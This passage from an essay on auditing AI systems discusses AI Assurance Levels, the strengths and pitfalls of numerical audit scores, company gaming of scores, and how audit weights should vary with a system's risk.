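A score of 0.40 for domain risk could come from a year-long trial or from an afternoon spent reviewing the company's slides, and neither a weighted sum nor a minimum shows which. In their plan for auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate separately how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

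| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Also how well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
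| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor might send the filter 1,000 such requests and confirm the figure, assuming the company provided the same filter the public gets. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read internal incident records and interview the engineers who can switch the filter off. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not prepared a special version for the test or hidden the records of a failure.

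The level describes the audit, not the system, so an audit at either AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find a model dangerous or fine. Buyers may well confuse the two, as they do with certificates, and a company could advertise its "AAL-2" status without mentioning what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state the level next to the scope, conclusions and reasoning, which would help if people read the full report.

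Auditors need more access at higher levels. They may need to see the model's internals, training records, the company's allocation of computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. This makes deep audits slow and expensive, and leaks more damaging. Brundage and colleagues consider the choice of level complex and recommend research and pilot projects for the upper two levels.

Assurance levels suit most audits better than points do, because the parts of an audit seldom have equally good evidence. An auditor might have excellent records for compliance but only the company's own tests for domain risk. A single level for the whole report would hide this difference. It would be more honest to give each part its own level, and to give any conclusion that depends on several parts the lowest of their levels.

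### Uses and misuses of scores

People who run audits need a way to set priorities. A department with 40 systems and two reviewers has to decide where to begin, and 40 written assessments won't help much with that. Muhammad and colleagues give the example of a manager deciding whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system that has drifted. Cybersecurity teams have long used numerical scores to decide which software flaws to repair first.

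A published score also lets anyone see its assumptions and object to them, such as Canada's choice to give data more points than impact. An auditor who relies on "overall professional judgement" also uses weights, but keeps them private and may change them from one audit to the next.

The evidence is mixed on whether scores make auditors more consistent, as supporters expect. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, built an AI agent that scores 30 controls from 0 to 5. The agent assessed three invented companies, which received 23%, 33% and 71%. Two people then independently checked all 90 assessments. They agreed with each other on 72.2% and disagreed on the other 25, even though the list and scale were fixed and the researcher had prepared tidy evidence. Real companies' records would probably lead to more disagreement.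 The ranking of the three companies is more trustworthy than the exact percentages because 71% is well above the other two scores, though 23% and 33% are closer together.

Small disagreements between assessors can decide the result when a total is close to the threshold. The system in the worked case above passed with 0.72. If honest assessors could put its domain score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, its total could be anywhere from 0.685 to 0.755, which includes both passing and failing results. Reporting a range would be less convenient but more accurate, because the assessors' judgements are not precise enough to justify the second decimal place.

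The scores may also measure different things. A compliance score of 0.95 might mean that a company met 95 of 100 requirements, while a domain score of 0.40 might be an expert's rating of how acceptable the remaining risk is. If the two are added, the weights have to convert them to a common scale as well as reflect how much each part matters.

Companies will work on whatever earns points with the least effort. If a new policy document adds as much to the total as a three-month trial, they will write the document. Cut-offs, such as the one at Canada's 62nd mitigation point, make this most likely. Auditors can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of answers and giving no credit for a document unless someone can show that staff follow it.

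A hazard missing from an audit's checklist has no effect on the score. Bhaladhare found that the first version of NIST's risk framework had no dedicated category for three of the ten risks in a widely used list of the main security risks for language models. One of them was unbounded consumption, where users or attackers run up enormous computing costs. A system could have scored perfectly on a checklist drawn only from that framework and still have been vulnerable to all three. Every scoring system should let auditors record concerns the checklist doesn't cover and count them toward the score.

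Scores are safer for deciding which system to examine first than for deciding which system may go on sale. Wrongly approving a system puts a bad tool into use on a hospital ward, whereas a mistake in the review order delays a review by a few months.

### Weights that change with the risk

A fixed set of weights for all systems would be convenient, but a spelling checker and a model that can design viruses don't need the same audit. Canada's levels already reflect some of the differences. Effects that are brief and reversible point to Level I, while those that are irreversible and permanent point to Level IV. Four features seem most important:

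| Feature of the system | What should get more weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe possible harm | The sector assessment, with independent evidence and power to block release | A sepsis tool has to pass a silent trial before nurses see any alerts |
| Novelty | Open-ended work on risks, because fixed rules may not cover them yet | Assessors of a bank's first payment agent spend a week trying to make it misbehave |
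| Harm that people can easily undo | Monitoring, with a gradual start and a quick way to reverse mistakes | An online shop tries a new recommendation system on 1% of customers |
| Fast change | Monitoring, with automated tests on every version | A chatbot's developer reruns 5,000 test conversations before each update |

The severity of possible harm and the speed at which a system changes can justify different ways of dividing an audit budget. A frontier model may change every few weeks, which is a reason to spend most of the budget on monitoring after release. But it could also contribute to an irreversible disaster, which monitoring might catch too late. An auditor using a single set of percentages would have to put one concern ahead of the other.

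Keeping the four meanings of weight separate makes this easier, and the developer does not need to assign any of the parts a number between 0 and 1. It could let tests for the gravest dangers block each new version, while spending most of its hours on automating those tests so that they take a day instead of three months. The compliance check might take only a few hours and still be able to block a version, since its purpose would be to confirm that nobody skipped a test.

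A locked model for car loans is at the other extreme. Its errors cost money, the bank can correct many of them, and the software doesn't change by itself. A yearly comparison of predicted and actual defaults, plus a check against a fixed list of anti-discrimination rules, may be enough until the economy or the bank's customers change.

Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the results. A company that already knows it scored 0.95 for compliance and 0.40 for domain risk will find good arguments for weights that give it a higher combined score, such as 0.72. An auditor can prevent this by writing the weights, the minimums and the reasons for them into the contract, much as the FDA's predetermined change control plans specify changes in advance. If something unexpected turns up later, such as an unlisted hazard, the auditor should be able to add a minimum but not remove one.
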